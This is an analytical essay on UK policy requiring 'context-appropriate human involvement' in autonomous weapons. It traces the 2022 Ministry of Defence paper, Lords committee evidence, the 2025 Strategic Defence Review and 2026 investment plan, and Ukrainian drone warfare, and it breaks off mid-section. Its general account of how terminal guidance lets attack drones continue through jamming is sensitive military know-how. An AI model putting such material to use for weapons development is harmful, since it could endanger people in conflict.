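# UK policy on human involvement in weapons after the 2025 Strategic Defence Review and the drone war in Ukraine

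## What has the UK promised about human involvement in weapons?

UK policy on autonomous weapons concerns the part people must play in using them. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A few such weapons are decades old, including naval guns that shoot down missiles faster than a sailor could react. The drone war in Ukraine has made it plausible that armies will use thousands of them, and the UK is moving in that direction. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for many more uncrewed and autonomous systems, and the Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 funded them. The commitment that governs the use of autonomous weapons dates from June 2022.

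### The 2022 sentence and its status

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its position in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a short policy statement that accompanied a longer strategy on artificial intelligence. The ministry declined to rule out AI in weapons but said "there must be context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify ...". The next sentence is much more permissive. Involvement "could" be real-time supervision, or control exercised in advance by setting the system's "operational parameters", which in practice would mean limits such as where the weapon may search, for how long, and for what.

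An annex deals with lethal autonomous weapon systems, the term diplomats at the United Nations use for the subject. There the ministry called it "not acceptable" for weapons to do those three things without such involvement, and it opposed the creation and use of systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The word "meaningful" makes the annex slightly stronger than the main text. The reference to the lifecycle obliges the ministry to involve people from design to disposal, but it also makes the moment of attack only one of many points at which their involvement can count.

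All of this is policy. No Act of Parliament contains the requirement, so a government could rewrite it without a vote. The UK Ministry of Defence lists the document on its website as a "policy paper" of the Johnson government, and ministers presented it to Parliament in June 2022 as a "policy document", according to Hansard, the official record. The ministry still cited it in a 2025 report on AI ethics, after that government had left office.

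International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the UK whatever its policy papers contain. Three of its duties matter here. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to check what a target is, and to call off the attack if it proves to be civilian. In its 2022 paper the ministry listed distinction, proportionality, necessity and humanity, but not precautions. The omission has no legal effect, since the UK has ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the duty. It is still odd, because autonomy affects this duty most. A commander with no link to a weapon in flight cannot call it off, so the checking has to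 happen before launch.

Article 36 of the same treaty obliges states to review the legality of every new weapon. British ministers hold that this body of law is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, disagrees and has called for new binding rules. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) builds on that call.

### Which weapons the sentence covers

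The three verbs are joined by "and", so read literally, the requirement applies only to a weapon that recognises something as a possible target, picks it out for attack, and attacks it. It covers a drone ordered to search ten square kilometres and strike any tank it finds. It does not cover a small drone whose operator marks a particular lorry on a screen and lets terminal guidance (software that steers the weapon over the last stretch) do the rest, because a person has identified and selected the target. Nor does it cover a decision-support system, which is software that finds and ranks targets for an officer to choose from, because that system attacks nothing.

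The ministry's ethical principles for AI, published in the same paper, apply to every military use, including the excluded cases. They require a clear account of who is responsible and how those people exercise control. But the specific requirement about weapons is narrower than it first sounds, and much of the software now changing how armies choose targets falls outside it.

Other definitions use two verbs, leaving out "identify". Georgia Hinds of the ICRC told a House of Lords committee that her organisation counts as autonomous any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, including some air defence systems already in service. Leaving out "identify" probably makes little difference in practice, since a machine that selects a target has usually had to identify it first. It could matter when a person supplies the identification, such as a photograph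 of a vehicle type, and the weapon searches for a match. The government does not seem to have said whether such a weapon would count as autonomous.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each attack. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then authorises each stage of the engagement. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can proceed unless somebody stops it. The usual example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the Royal Navy mounts on its ships against incoming missiles. Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, told the Lords that the crew can work it by hand or let it find targets and open fire automatically (Hansard, 2024).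 A sailor watching it can still switch it off. A human is *out* of the loop when nobody approves or supervises the attack once the weapon is active, as with an anti-tank mine that a soldier lays and leaves for a passing vehicle to set off.

The 2022 sentence does not commit the UK to any one of these arrangements. Supervision in real time would put a human on the loop. Setting parameters in advance and then letting the weapon run would leave the human out of the loop at the moment of attack. The UK Ministry of Defence openly allowed for this, writing that people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous" control without always supervising in real time, and that insisting on supervision might hamper operations for no good reason. Its example was a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire before anyone could react.

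The ministry's example is reasonable but favourable, because there are few civilians at sea, the targets are missiles, and the engagement lasts seconds. The ministry did not give an example where the targets are people and the weapon searches for an hour.

### What "context-appropriate" leaves open

What the promise requires depends mostly on the meaning of "context-appropriate". The fullest official explanation of the term came twenty months later, in the UK Ministry of Defence's reply to a Lords inquiry, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It said the context includes the weapon's purpose, the physical and digital surroundings, the threat, the risks in the system's own behaviour and the regulations that apply, and that these shape "the type and timing of human involvement". A battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than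 a crowded city would.

The ministry's reply requires the people involved to be authorised, suitably qualified and experienced, but it is vague about their role. They need not be the ones who launch the weapon, because some of the relevant decisions, the ministry wrote, lie with other parts of the department "and beyond". An engineer who sets the list of objects that a drone may attack could count, as could the officer who approves the area of operations.

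The ministry was equally broad about *when* humans must be involved. It listed controls before use (testing, training, risk management), during use (targeting procedures, parameters, monitoring) and after use (reports and investigations), but did not make any one of them essential. A weapon with exhaustive testing and no monitoring might satisfy the phrase in one setting and fail it in another, and the text's only guidance on telling which is to judge case by case.

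The gap is widest on the power to *stop* an attack. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "control", and the ministry described it as the exercise of judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what a system does. Someone who sets software in advance to confine a drone to a stretch of front line that civilians have left, and to shut it down after twenty minutes, has made a decision that protects people. But that person may still have no power to refuse a particular strike, and neither the 2022 sentence nor the 2024 explanation guarantees that anyone will have it.

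The ministry's answer to this worry is that human involvement amounts to control. In 2024 it wrote of "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". This could be an assurance that the stronger standard, meaningful control, applies. It could also be a definition under which any involvement that officials judge appropriate counts as meaningful control, in which case it adds nothing to a promise of appropriate involvement. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, told the Lords in April 2024 that the ministry would always have context-appropriate human involvement and "therefore" meaningful human control. He gave no argument that the first ensures the second.

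### The promise about fully autonomous weapons

The UK has also made a promise that ministers repeat more often than the requirement. In the 2022 annex, the ministry wrote that the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them".

Ministers tend to give the two promises together, as if they meant the same thing. Forces News quoted the defence minister James Cartlidge giving both in 2023, when an MP asked whether weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. Neither promise commits the UK to that. The requirement of human involvement sets a condition for every weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, including those the UK is free to own. The other promise covers only fully autonomous weapons, which the government says it does not have and does not currently intend to develop. The government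 could change that intention without breaking a rule, and a promise not to develop such weapons does not necessarily rule out buying them, although the annex partly closes that gap by opposing the "creation and use" of uncontrolled systems.

The requirement applies to the drone in the earlier example, which searches ten square kilometres for tanks, so somebody has to decide what human involvement is appropriate. The promise about full autonomy probably does not cover that drone if a person launched it and set its limits.

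The scope of the promise then depends on the word "fully". Until at least 2018, the ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The British campaign group Article 36 objected in *Lords AI committee* that no such machine existed, so the UK could adopt weapons with too little human control and truthfully say that none was autonomous. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI asked the government to bring its definition into line with other countries'. The government replied in a written parliamentary answer that experts at the UN had yet to agree on a definition.

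By 2022 the ministry had dropped the demanding definition from its policy without putting an explicit one in its place. In a 2024 submission to the UN, however, the UK government described fully autonomous weapons as those that operate "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. Under that description, a weapon with appropriate human involvement and someone answerable for it cannot be fully autonomous, however little anyone does after launch. The promise not to have fully autonomous weapons therefore depends on what counts as "appropriate", as does the requirement for human involvement.

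### What ministers said when asked to define the phrase

In September 2022 a member of the Lords asked how the ministry would elaborate the concept of human involvement so that officers had guidance on which weapons and practices were acceptable. Baroness Goldie replied, in the UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), that officials were exploring how to put the policy into effect, including through "further elaboration" of the phrase. In the meantime, she pointed to the military lawyers who review new weapons and whose findings feed into instructions for use.

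On 7 September 2023, in its thirteenth evidence session, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee questioned Cartlidge and Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior official. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), is the most revealing source on what the phrase means to the people who apply it, because members kept asking about particular weapons.

Cartlidge said the Phalanx gun satisfies the policy because a commanding officer has to switch it on, and does so when the situation calls for it. If the gun "could just choose to come on and engage", he said, it would be fully autonomous. He also discussed the anti-tank mine. Nobody interacts with it once a soldier has laid it, but people designed it for a narrow purpose that complies with the law. Lincoln added that British forces put up signs around a minefield. Lord Fairfax asked whether a weapon that complied with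 humanitarian law but had no human involvement would be acceptable. Cartlidge did not answer directly, but replied that such a weapon would be fully autonomous and that the UK had none.

In Fairfax's last example, 100,000 small drones attack Britain, and a person authorises the release of a defending swarm whose drones then decide for themselves how to engage. He asked whether that one command would be enough. Cartlidge stressed that the case was hypothetical and answered that tight programming would "arguably" make the swarm compatible with the policy, so long as it was not fully autonomous. Fairfax replied that the drones in his example were fully autonomous once released. Lincoln went back to the whole life cycle and the parameters that designers would set.

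It would be unfair to read too much into these exchanges, because the answers were spoken, the swarm was fighting other drones, and both men insisted throughout that the law of armed conflict applied. They do show where the witnesses put the outer limit. By Cartlidge's account, a weapon becomes fully autonomous when it can activate itself, and almost nobody is proposing to build such a weapon. The dispute is about weapons that choose among targets after a person turns them on. For these, the witnesses' answer depended on design limits and circumstances.

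### The Lords' recommendations and the government's refusal

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Its main complaint on this subject was that the UK had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. In its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee called this surprising and rejected the ministry's argument that a definition would soon become outdated. It proposed two definitions. A *fully* autonomous weapon could, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A *partially* autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of decision-making in those functions.

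The members were less sure about human involvement. They recognised that a minimum level is hard to set because it depends on the complexity of the system, the operator's training, and where and for how long the weapon is used. They "noted" the ministry's explanation of its phrase without endorsing it, and asked the government to embed human control at every stage, above all in selecting and attacking targets. They also wanted operators to have enough training and confidence to override a machine. One witness had been more positive about the phrase, suggesting in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the concept could "get some traction" and that working through its meaning might help.

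The committee's proposed definition of full autonomy depends on what a weapon can do after activation, whereas Cartlidge's account depended on who activates it. The drone that hunts tanks in a set area would be fully autonomous under the committee's definition but permissible under Cartlidge's account. Phalanx in automatic mode might also count as fully autonomous, though it is debatable whether firing at a missile is "lethal force". If ministers had accepted the definition, they would have had to check the statement that the UK possesses no fully autonomous weapons, and quite possibly withdraw it.

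In February 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it did not intend to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons "at this time". Its reasons were partly diplomatic. It said campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, while Russia was at war in Europe and adversaries would not feel bound. The ministry also objected that a definition based on what a machine can do could cover a system that its operators never allow to act autonomously. This objection has some merit, since a gun with an automatic mode that nobody uses poses no special problem. But a definition based on use would meet this objection, and the ministry did not propose one. It largely agreed with the committee on training and accountability, and it promised internal rules on assurance, which became *JSP 936 Part 1*.

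The Lords debated the reply on 19 April 2024 (Hansard). Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, gave it qualified approval. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, was more critical, saying that making policy without a definition was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret. He also cited a warning from Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo, an ethicist at Oxford, that loose definitions let unscrupulous states build autonomous weapons without calling them that. Minto replied that those same states would exploit a definition to constrain responsible ones, and that the real safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, "not a definition or document".

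Parliament can see only the documents, which is a problem for Minto's position. If the safeguard lies in what people do with each weapon, somebody outside the ministry needs a way to tell whether their involvement is adequate. By April 2024 the government had published examples and lists of factors but no minimum level of involvement. Campaigners had already raised this problem in their first reaction. Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* welcomed the admission that some line exists but complained that the government had not said where it was.

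### Kept, stretched, or too loose to be broken

The commitment could turn out in three ways when applied to the weapons that the UK now plans to buy. It is *kept* if, for each weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, identifiable people make decisions that really constrain what it strikes, and if those decisions suit the place and the target as the ministry said they would in 2024, with less autonomy in a city than at sea. It is *stretched* if ministers keep repeating the commitment while people exercise less control in practice, for example by giving one approval for a hundred attacks instead of one for each, or by setting parameters so broad that they could not foresee the targets. It is *too loose to be broken* if every weapon that the UK might plausibly field would pass the test, because someone always designed it, bought it and switched it on. Ministers could then say truthfully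 that they had kept their word, but Parliament would learn nothing from the statement about who decides what to attack.

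## What did the 2025 Strategic Defence Review and its spending plan commit the UK to build?

Most of the weapons that will test the commitment do not exist yet. The UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) is the closest thing to a list of them. Three outsiders led the review: Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary who later ran NATO; General Sir Richard Barrons; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy specialist. They made 62 recommendations, and the government accepted them all on 2 June 2025. Most set a direction without giving quantities. The available quantities came a year later, in the UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026).

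Both documents use "uncrewed" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard. It may run itself, or a person may steer it remotely. The Strategic Defence Review defines "data fabric", "digital twin" and "evergreen contract" in footnotes, but not "autonomous". In the 2026 plan, the defence secretary's foreword promises over £5bn for "advanced uncrewed systems", and the summary two pages later promises the same sum for "autonomous systems". The word "autonomous" in a programme's description is therefore weak evidence about who decides to fire.

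### The mix of people and machines in each service

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called a shift towards autonomy and AI an "immediate priority" for the UK's non-nuclear forces. It recommended adding large numbers of uncrewed and autonomous systems to those forces within five years, citing Ukraine as proof that such systems are accurate, lethal and cheap. Each service would move to a "high-low" mix of a few expensive crewed machines alongside many cheaper machines.

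The Strategic Defence Review said a "20-40-40" mix was "likely to be necessary" for the Army. Crewed platforms such as armoured vehicles would make up 20 per cent. They would control the next 40 per cent, reusable machines such as drones that survive repeated missions. The last 40 per cent would be "consumables": rockets, shells, missiles and drones that fly once and explode. The review does not explain what the percentages measure. They can hardly measure the number of items, since artillery shells alone would far outnumber everything else. The government accepted all 62 of the review's formal recommendations, but the ratio is not among them, so the government did not strictly accept it.

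The Army's method for using this mix is "Recce-Strike" ("recce" is short for reconnaissance). Its main programme, Project ASGARD, connects surveillance, AI and long-range weapons through the Digital Targeting Web, a network planned for 2027, so that soldiers can find and hit targets faster and further away. The reviewers wanted a ten-fold rise in the Army's lethality compared with a conventional armoured brigade. They did not say how to calculate this increase, but they asked the ministry to develop a measure of lethality. ASGARD is further along than most of the review's ideas. Soldiers tried parts of it during an exercise in Estonia in May 2025, and the government says British forces there now use it.

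The Navy's aircraft carriers would get "hybrid" air wings, in which crewed F-35B jets fly with autonomous aircraft and single-use drones. In the North Atlantic, frigates, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles would hunt Russian submarines together, using AI to pick out the submarines' sound. The Strategic Defence Review also suggested exploring whether the Type 45, the Navy's air-defence destroyer, could develop into a "minimally crewed or autonomous air dominance system".

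A year later the government turned that suggestion into a plan. *Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation* reports that the government shelved the Type 83, the crewed destroyer meant to replace the Type 45, and chose to buy at least six crewed "Common Combat Vessels" as hubs for drones. Each would direct uncrewed ships, some carrying missiles (the Type 91) and others carrying radar (the Type 94).

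The RAF would fly autonomous aircraft beside its crewed jets for air defence, strike and electronic attack. The reviewers were more cautious here than elsewhere, and wrote that a crewed fighter would stay at the centre of the force until AI and autonomy reach "the necessary levels of capability and trust". Over four years, the government plans to spend £8.6bn on a new crewed fighter with Japan and Italy, and £300m on autonomous jets.

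### What the reviewers wrote about judgement, ethics and law

None of the 62 recommendations in the 2025 Strategic Defence Review deals with human control of weapons. The review neither repeats nor revises the 2022 wording, "context-appropriate human involvement". It also does not use the phrase "human in the loop" or mention international humanitarian law.

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review comments on the ethics of military technology only once, in a chapter on threats. According to that chapter, new technologies are advancing faster than the rules to govern them, and rival countries are "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" when they build and use such technologies. The chapter then lists the technologies.

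The remark could be a warning about what British forces may face. It could also support an argument that the UK cannot safely hold itself to a stricter standard than its enemies. The reviewers did not make that argument, and the phrase "common ethical standards" seems to imply that the UK has standards and will keep them. But the Ministry of Defence had already used the same premise in 2024 to help justify its refusal to define autonomous weapons. Anyone who wants to loosen the policy could use it again, and the review includes nothing to counter them, such as a statement that British standards hold whatever others do.

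The Review's passages on decision-making are mostly about speed. The introduction describes modern war as a matter of networks, "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed". Taken literally, this means that machines decide. In the box on Project ASGARD, however, AI provides "machine-speed decision support", which means that it advises and a person decides. This difference is central to a policy on human involvement, but the Review does not discuss it. It also describes a Digital Targeting Web that connects "sensors" (which find targets), "deciders" (people or machines that choose) and "effectors" (weapons), without specifying that a decider must be human.

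The RAF chapter's sentence about trust comes closest to a view on when machines should take over. It treats crewed fighters as necessary only until the technology is good enough. Someone on the ground can still approve a strike by an uncrewed aircraft, so removing the pilot does not have to mean removing people from the decision to attack. The reviewers did not explain whose trust they meant or how anyone would earn it.

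In a box on nuclear weapons, the Strategic Defence Review sets out existing policy, notes that it is unchanged, and states that only the Prime Minister can authorise use. So the reviewers were willing to restate a settled policy on the use of force when they thought it important, but they did not restate the 2022 policy on autonomous weapons. Nuclear weapons are a special case, and the reviewers may simply have taken the 2022 policy for granted. The omission is still odd in a document that puts autonomy at the centre of the future force.

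The remaining references are minor. The Strategic Defence Review noted that laser weapons might reduce collateral damage. It also claimed that autonomous systems are more accurate, which could protect civilians if the systems aim at the right targets. It asked for looser safety rules, not changes to the law of war, so that the Navy and industry could test autonomous vessels in designated areas of sea. It recommended "common-sense judgement" to line managers applying personnel policy, but gave no equivalent advice to people using weapons.

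The 2022 requirement remains policy until ministers withdraw or replace it, even though the review left it out. In the 2026 plan, the UK Government promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", along with policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use. Because the 2022 requirement was published alongside the previous AI strategy, the new strategy is an obvious place for ministers to restate it, reword it or let it lapse.

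### How much money there is, and how much of it is new

Ministers have announced "£5bn" twice, for different things. The first announcement, the UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, came with the review. It committed more than £4bn to autonomous systems and nearly £1bn to lasers and other directed-energy weapons, all within the current Parliament. Tamara Rozouvan's *UK to invest GBP5 billion for autonomous systems and directed energy weapons* reports that more than £2bn of the £4bn was new. The rest was presumably already in the budget.

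The second £5bn is in the Defence Investment Plan, which the UK Government published on 30 June 2026. This time the whole sum, "over £5bn", is for autonomous systems, and it covers the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030.

The £5bn probably includes most of the earlier £4bn, since the two sums cover much the same years and the same kind of equipment, so adding them together would be a mistake. The increase appears to be about £1bn, but it could be rather more, because anything the ministry spent on drones before April 2026 counts towards the £4bn but not the £5bn. The government does not seem to have published a reconciliation of the two figures.

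The plan does break the second sum down. These are the items in its list of autonomy spending that have a price:

| What the money is for | Four-year sum |
|---|---|
| Hybrid fleet: uncrewed missile, radar and underwater vessels, and the crewed hub ships | at least £1.3bn |
| Autonomous mine hunting | £1.1bn |
| Cheap expendable systems and weapons for land forces, commandos and special forces | £400m |
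| Project CORVUS: long-range surveillance, including new drones | £310m |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310m |
| Autonomous jets | £300m |
| Project PANTHEON: autonomous systems for aircraft carriers | almost £250m |
| Seabed systems to protect infrastructure | £230m |
| Project NYX: armed drones to work with Apache helicopters | £220m |
| Long-range one-way attack drones | at least £210m |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150m |
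| Small drones and other payloads launched from aircraft | £50m |

The priced entries add up to about £4.8bn. The unpriced ones, which include a new Uncrewed Systems Taskforce and work with Australia and the United States on underwater drones, could account for the difference.

Only about a sixth of the priced total, some £830m, is for items plainly meant for attack: NYX, the one-way drones and the cheap systems for land forces. About two-fifths goes to mine hunting, seabed protection, surveillance and the drone centre. The remainder, mainly ships, carrier aircraft and jets, could carry weapons or sensors, and much of it will pay for development. The headline suggests a purchase of weapons. In the UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the minister told MPs that the £5bn was for "strike, protector and surveillance drones" and called it the country's largest ever investment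 in drone warfare.

Some of these sums appear more than once in the plan. The naval chapter has £1.5bn for the "Hybrid Navy", which looks like the hybrid fleet and Project PANTHEON added together. The whole £5bn is less than 2 per cent of the £298bn the government plans to spend on defence over the four years, and less than a twelfth of what the nuclear programme will receive.

The Strategic Defence Review called for a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre to begin work by February 2026, which was one of its firmer commitments. By June the government had set one up in Swindon. The centre's job is to lead on regulation and to set common technical standards and what the plan calls "assurance models", meaning ways to show that a system is safe and reliable enough to use. The centre could well be involved if the ministry ever turns "context-appropriate" into engineering requirements for drones.

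### What people would do in the funded systems

Project NYX is the clearest case of an armed machine working with a crew. The Army is to receive up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030, at a cost of £220m, to operate alongside its Apache attack helicopters. At a minimum of £9m each, including development, the drones are too expensive to treat as disposable. They will also fill part of the gap left by the Wildcat helicopter, which the Army will start to retire early in 2027.

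The plan's entries for the project describe the drones as working "alongside" or "paired with" the Apache, but don't specify what the Apache's crew controls. The crew might mark a vehicle on a screen and approve the shot (a human in the loop). They might let the drone choose its target but keep the power to stop it (a human on the loop). Or they might give it an area and a type of target and turn to other tasks. All three would fit the plan's description, and the third would raise the hardest questions under the 2022 policy. With only 24 drones, the Army could probably have a person approve every attack. Whether it will want to do so depends on how well the radio links hold up and how busy the crew are.

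In *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* (2026), a press release issued the day before the plan, the UK Government promised to bring StormShroud, an electronic-warfare drone, into service during 2026. The reviewers defined electronic warfare to include jamming signals and suppressing an enemy's ability to communicate or target. A drone that does this disrupts equipment without blowing it up, so it may not count as a weapon, and jamming may not count as an attack, under the 2022 requirement. If neither does, the requirement would not apply, and StormShroud could pick out and jam radars with nobody supervising it.

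That may be acceptable, since jamming a military radar seldom kills anyone directly. But other aircraft may rely on the jammer to reach their bombing targets, and then a machine's choice of which radar to suppress affects where people attack. The ministry's broader ethical principles for AI would still cover StormShroud.

The new fleet would make human involvement difficult by putting the missiles on one uncrewed ship, the radar on another, and the people on a third, the Common Combat Vessel, which the UK Government described as the "central brain". An officer there could approve each launch while the ships can communicate. If an enemy jams the link, the missile ship must either hold its fire or follow earlier instructions. The 2022 statement permits both. Holding fire could lose the fleet, and air defence at sea is the ministry's preferred example of a setting that justifies more autonomy,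 so the Navy may well choose to let the ship fire.

Fast autonomous boats are closer to use but have attracted less attention. In the naval chapter, the government reported spending £120m in the 2026–27 financial year to support a multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz. The money covers these boats, which are meant to "sense, track, identify, and defeat potential threats". This wording is close to the 2022 policy's "identify, select and attack", but it omits "select" and does not specify whether the boats do all this by themselves or a sailor picks the target. The strait is a busy shipping lane, which leaves less room for error than the open ocean. If the boats choose targets, the 2022 requirement already applies to them.

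The UK is also funding research that could change the role of people more than any of these. A unit called Taskforce RAID has £100m over four years to speed up military AI, and one of its four subjects is "swarms" of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. It works in sprints of six to nine months, so results could reach the forces well before the new ships do.

### Whether any of it will arrive

The UK has a poor record of delivering what its defence reviews promise. The reviewers themselves wrote that earlier reviews had also promised transformation but had "seldom" achieved it. When the 2025 review came out, the Liberal Democrat defence spokeswoman Helen Maguire complained that there was no clear answer about where the money would come from, according to the BBC's *Defence plan will ensure UK is ready for war, minister says*. The government had promised a funded plan for autumn 2025 but didn't publish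 it until the end of June 2026. The defence publisher Janes described it as "long-delayed" in *UK DIP 2026* (2026).

By then Dan Jarvis had replaced John Healey as defence secretary, and Keir Starmer, who launched the plan, had announced his resignation as Prime Minister eight days earlier (Army Technology, 2026). A new Prime Minister could keep the plan, and the threats behind it remain, but a four-year budget depends on whoever holds office in its later years.

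The ministry's purchasing record is a more serious obstacle. In his foreword, Jarvis wrote that 47 of the 49 major projects the government inherited were late or over budget. He had a political reason to blame his predecessors, but the reviewers also criticised the system. They found that the ministry takes six and a half years on average to award a contract for a project worth more than £20m. At that pace, a project started when the plan came out would get its contract at the end of 2032, more than two years after the Army is supposed to have its NYX drones. The reviewers proposed limits of two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology, and NYX will test whether the ministry can meet them.

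The dates in the plan are tentative in other ways. The government promises a demonstrator for the autonomous jets, an aircraft for testing ideas rather than for combat, "by at least 2030". The first uncrewed missile ship is to be a prototype, which the Navy "aims" to have in service by 2030. The government has deliberately left some money unallocated after 2030 so that it can buy technology that does not exist yet. This is sensible when drones change every few months, but it means that nobody can say how many autonomous weapons the UK will own in 2035.

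The armed forces may also be short of people. The review ruled out cutting the number of regular personnel to pay for machines. A House of Lords Library briefing on the review and the plan noted some recent improvement in personnel figures but a longer decline in the number of trained personnel. If the forces acquire drones faster than people to supervise them, commanders will have a practical reason to assign more drones to each person.

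These doubts affect how much can be learned from the plan about the commitment on human involvement. That commitment is easy to keep for a ship that exists only as a drawing or a jet that may first fly in 2030. It will come under pressure first over equipment that is cheap, simple and nearly ready. The Army is to get an extra £50m within twelve months for RAPSTONE, a programme that buys such weapons quickly. ASGARD is already in Estonia, and the autonomous boats are for a mission already under way. The government must report to Parliament on the plan's progress every year, starting by July 2027. The report is supposed to cover delivery and changes in spending, but the plan does not require it to cover who decides when these systems fire.

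## Does the drone war in Ukraine show that weapons need more autonomy?

The 2025 review and the ministers who accepted it justify the turn to uncrewed and autonomous systems largely by pointing to Ukraine. The war there provides one strong argument for autonomy, which is that software can finish an attack when jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot. People often extend this to the much broader claim that weapons should choose what to attack, for which the evidence is weaker.

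### How a drone attack works, and how jamming stops it

The standard attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four rotors, a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot sits some kilometres behind the front, watches its video through goggles or on a screen, and flies it into the target by hand. This is hard because an FPV drone, unlike a consumer camera drone, does not steady itself, so the pilot has to control tilt, turn and throttle constantly. Jack Watling of RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) that a two-second delay in the video will probably cause a crash.

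The pilot depends on two radio signals, one bringing video back and one carrying commands out. A jammer drowns out both with powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units use portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or gun out to 200 or 300 metres, and larger equipment to disrupt whole areas, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, March 2025). Ukraine's own jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone drops towards the ground, so the pilot tends to lose contact in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

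Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack if jamming cuts the pilot's link after a target has been chosen. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system that Bondar describes, the pilot flies to the area while the screen shows how bad the interference is. If the link starts to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jamming. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The onboard computer then follows the chosen patch of the picture and steers towards it. The pilot can still adjust the aim while the link holds, and the drone carries on if the link fails. Another company, The Fourth Law, sells a module for between $50 and $100 that does much the same with one algorithm for tracking and another for flying.

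In both systems a person has picked the target before the software takes over, so the UK's 2022 requirement probably does not cover them.

### How much the guidance helps

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, equal to about 0.5 per cent of that output. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It is unclear whether the military met that goal, but the technology has since spread quickly. By July 2026 the defence journalist David Axe was reporting, in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), that FPV drones had received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026. He estimated that Ukraine was producing millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of the longer-range drones a year.

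Estimates of drones' share of the damage are high, but they measure different things. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Small Wars Journal (2026) cited Ukrainian estimates that drones contribute to up to 80 per cent of hits on Russian targets. A strike can miss, and a drone can contribute to a hit by spotting for a howitzer. The UK Ministry of Defence estimated that Russia had 415,000 people killed or gravely injured in 2025 (Forces News, *Drone kills*), but that total does not separate out the casualties caused by drones.

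All these shares come from one of the combatants, and drone crews film their hits more often than gunners do. Watling saw Ukrainian intelligence assessments suggesting that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as the public claims imply, because Russian crews recovered and repaired many of the others. Drones probably still cause most of the losses at the front.

Hit rates matter most to the question of autonomy, but the evidence for them is weaker than its wide circulation suggests. Bondar reported that guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, which would cut the drones needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian units and companies, some of which make the equipment. Nobody ran a trial with matched targets and pilots. In the same study, skilled pilots had a success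 rate of 30–50 per cent without guidance, so guidance might come closer to doubling their success rate than quadrupling it.

But an experienced officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that his pilots would never use "pixel lock", a common form of terminal guidance, while they still had video, because against most targets it causes "a massive reduction in effectiveness". It helped mainly against targets with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, antennas and other drones.

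The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Bondar's interviewees were comparing guided drones with drones that pilots often lose to jamming, while Watling's officer was talking about a pilot who still has a good picture. A skilled pilot can also aim for the thin armour at the back of a tank, whereas the guidance software of 2025 did not aim for a particular part of it. If both accounts are right, guidance helps mostly because the drone can carry on after losing its link to the pilot, and the software was not yet better than a good pilot at the attack itself. The software may well have improved since, and Axe thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem.

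### Fifty seconds and thirty minutes

The better Ukrainian drones cruise at about 20 metres a second. If the pilot of one has locked on to a particular lorry and the link fails 1 km short of it, the drone flies without its pilot for 50 seconds (1,000 ÷ 20). If a portable jammer on the lorry with a range of 300 metres cuts the link, that time is only 15 seconds.

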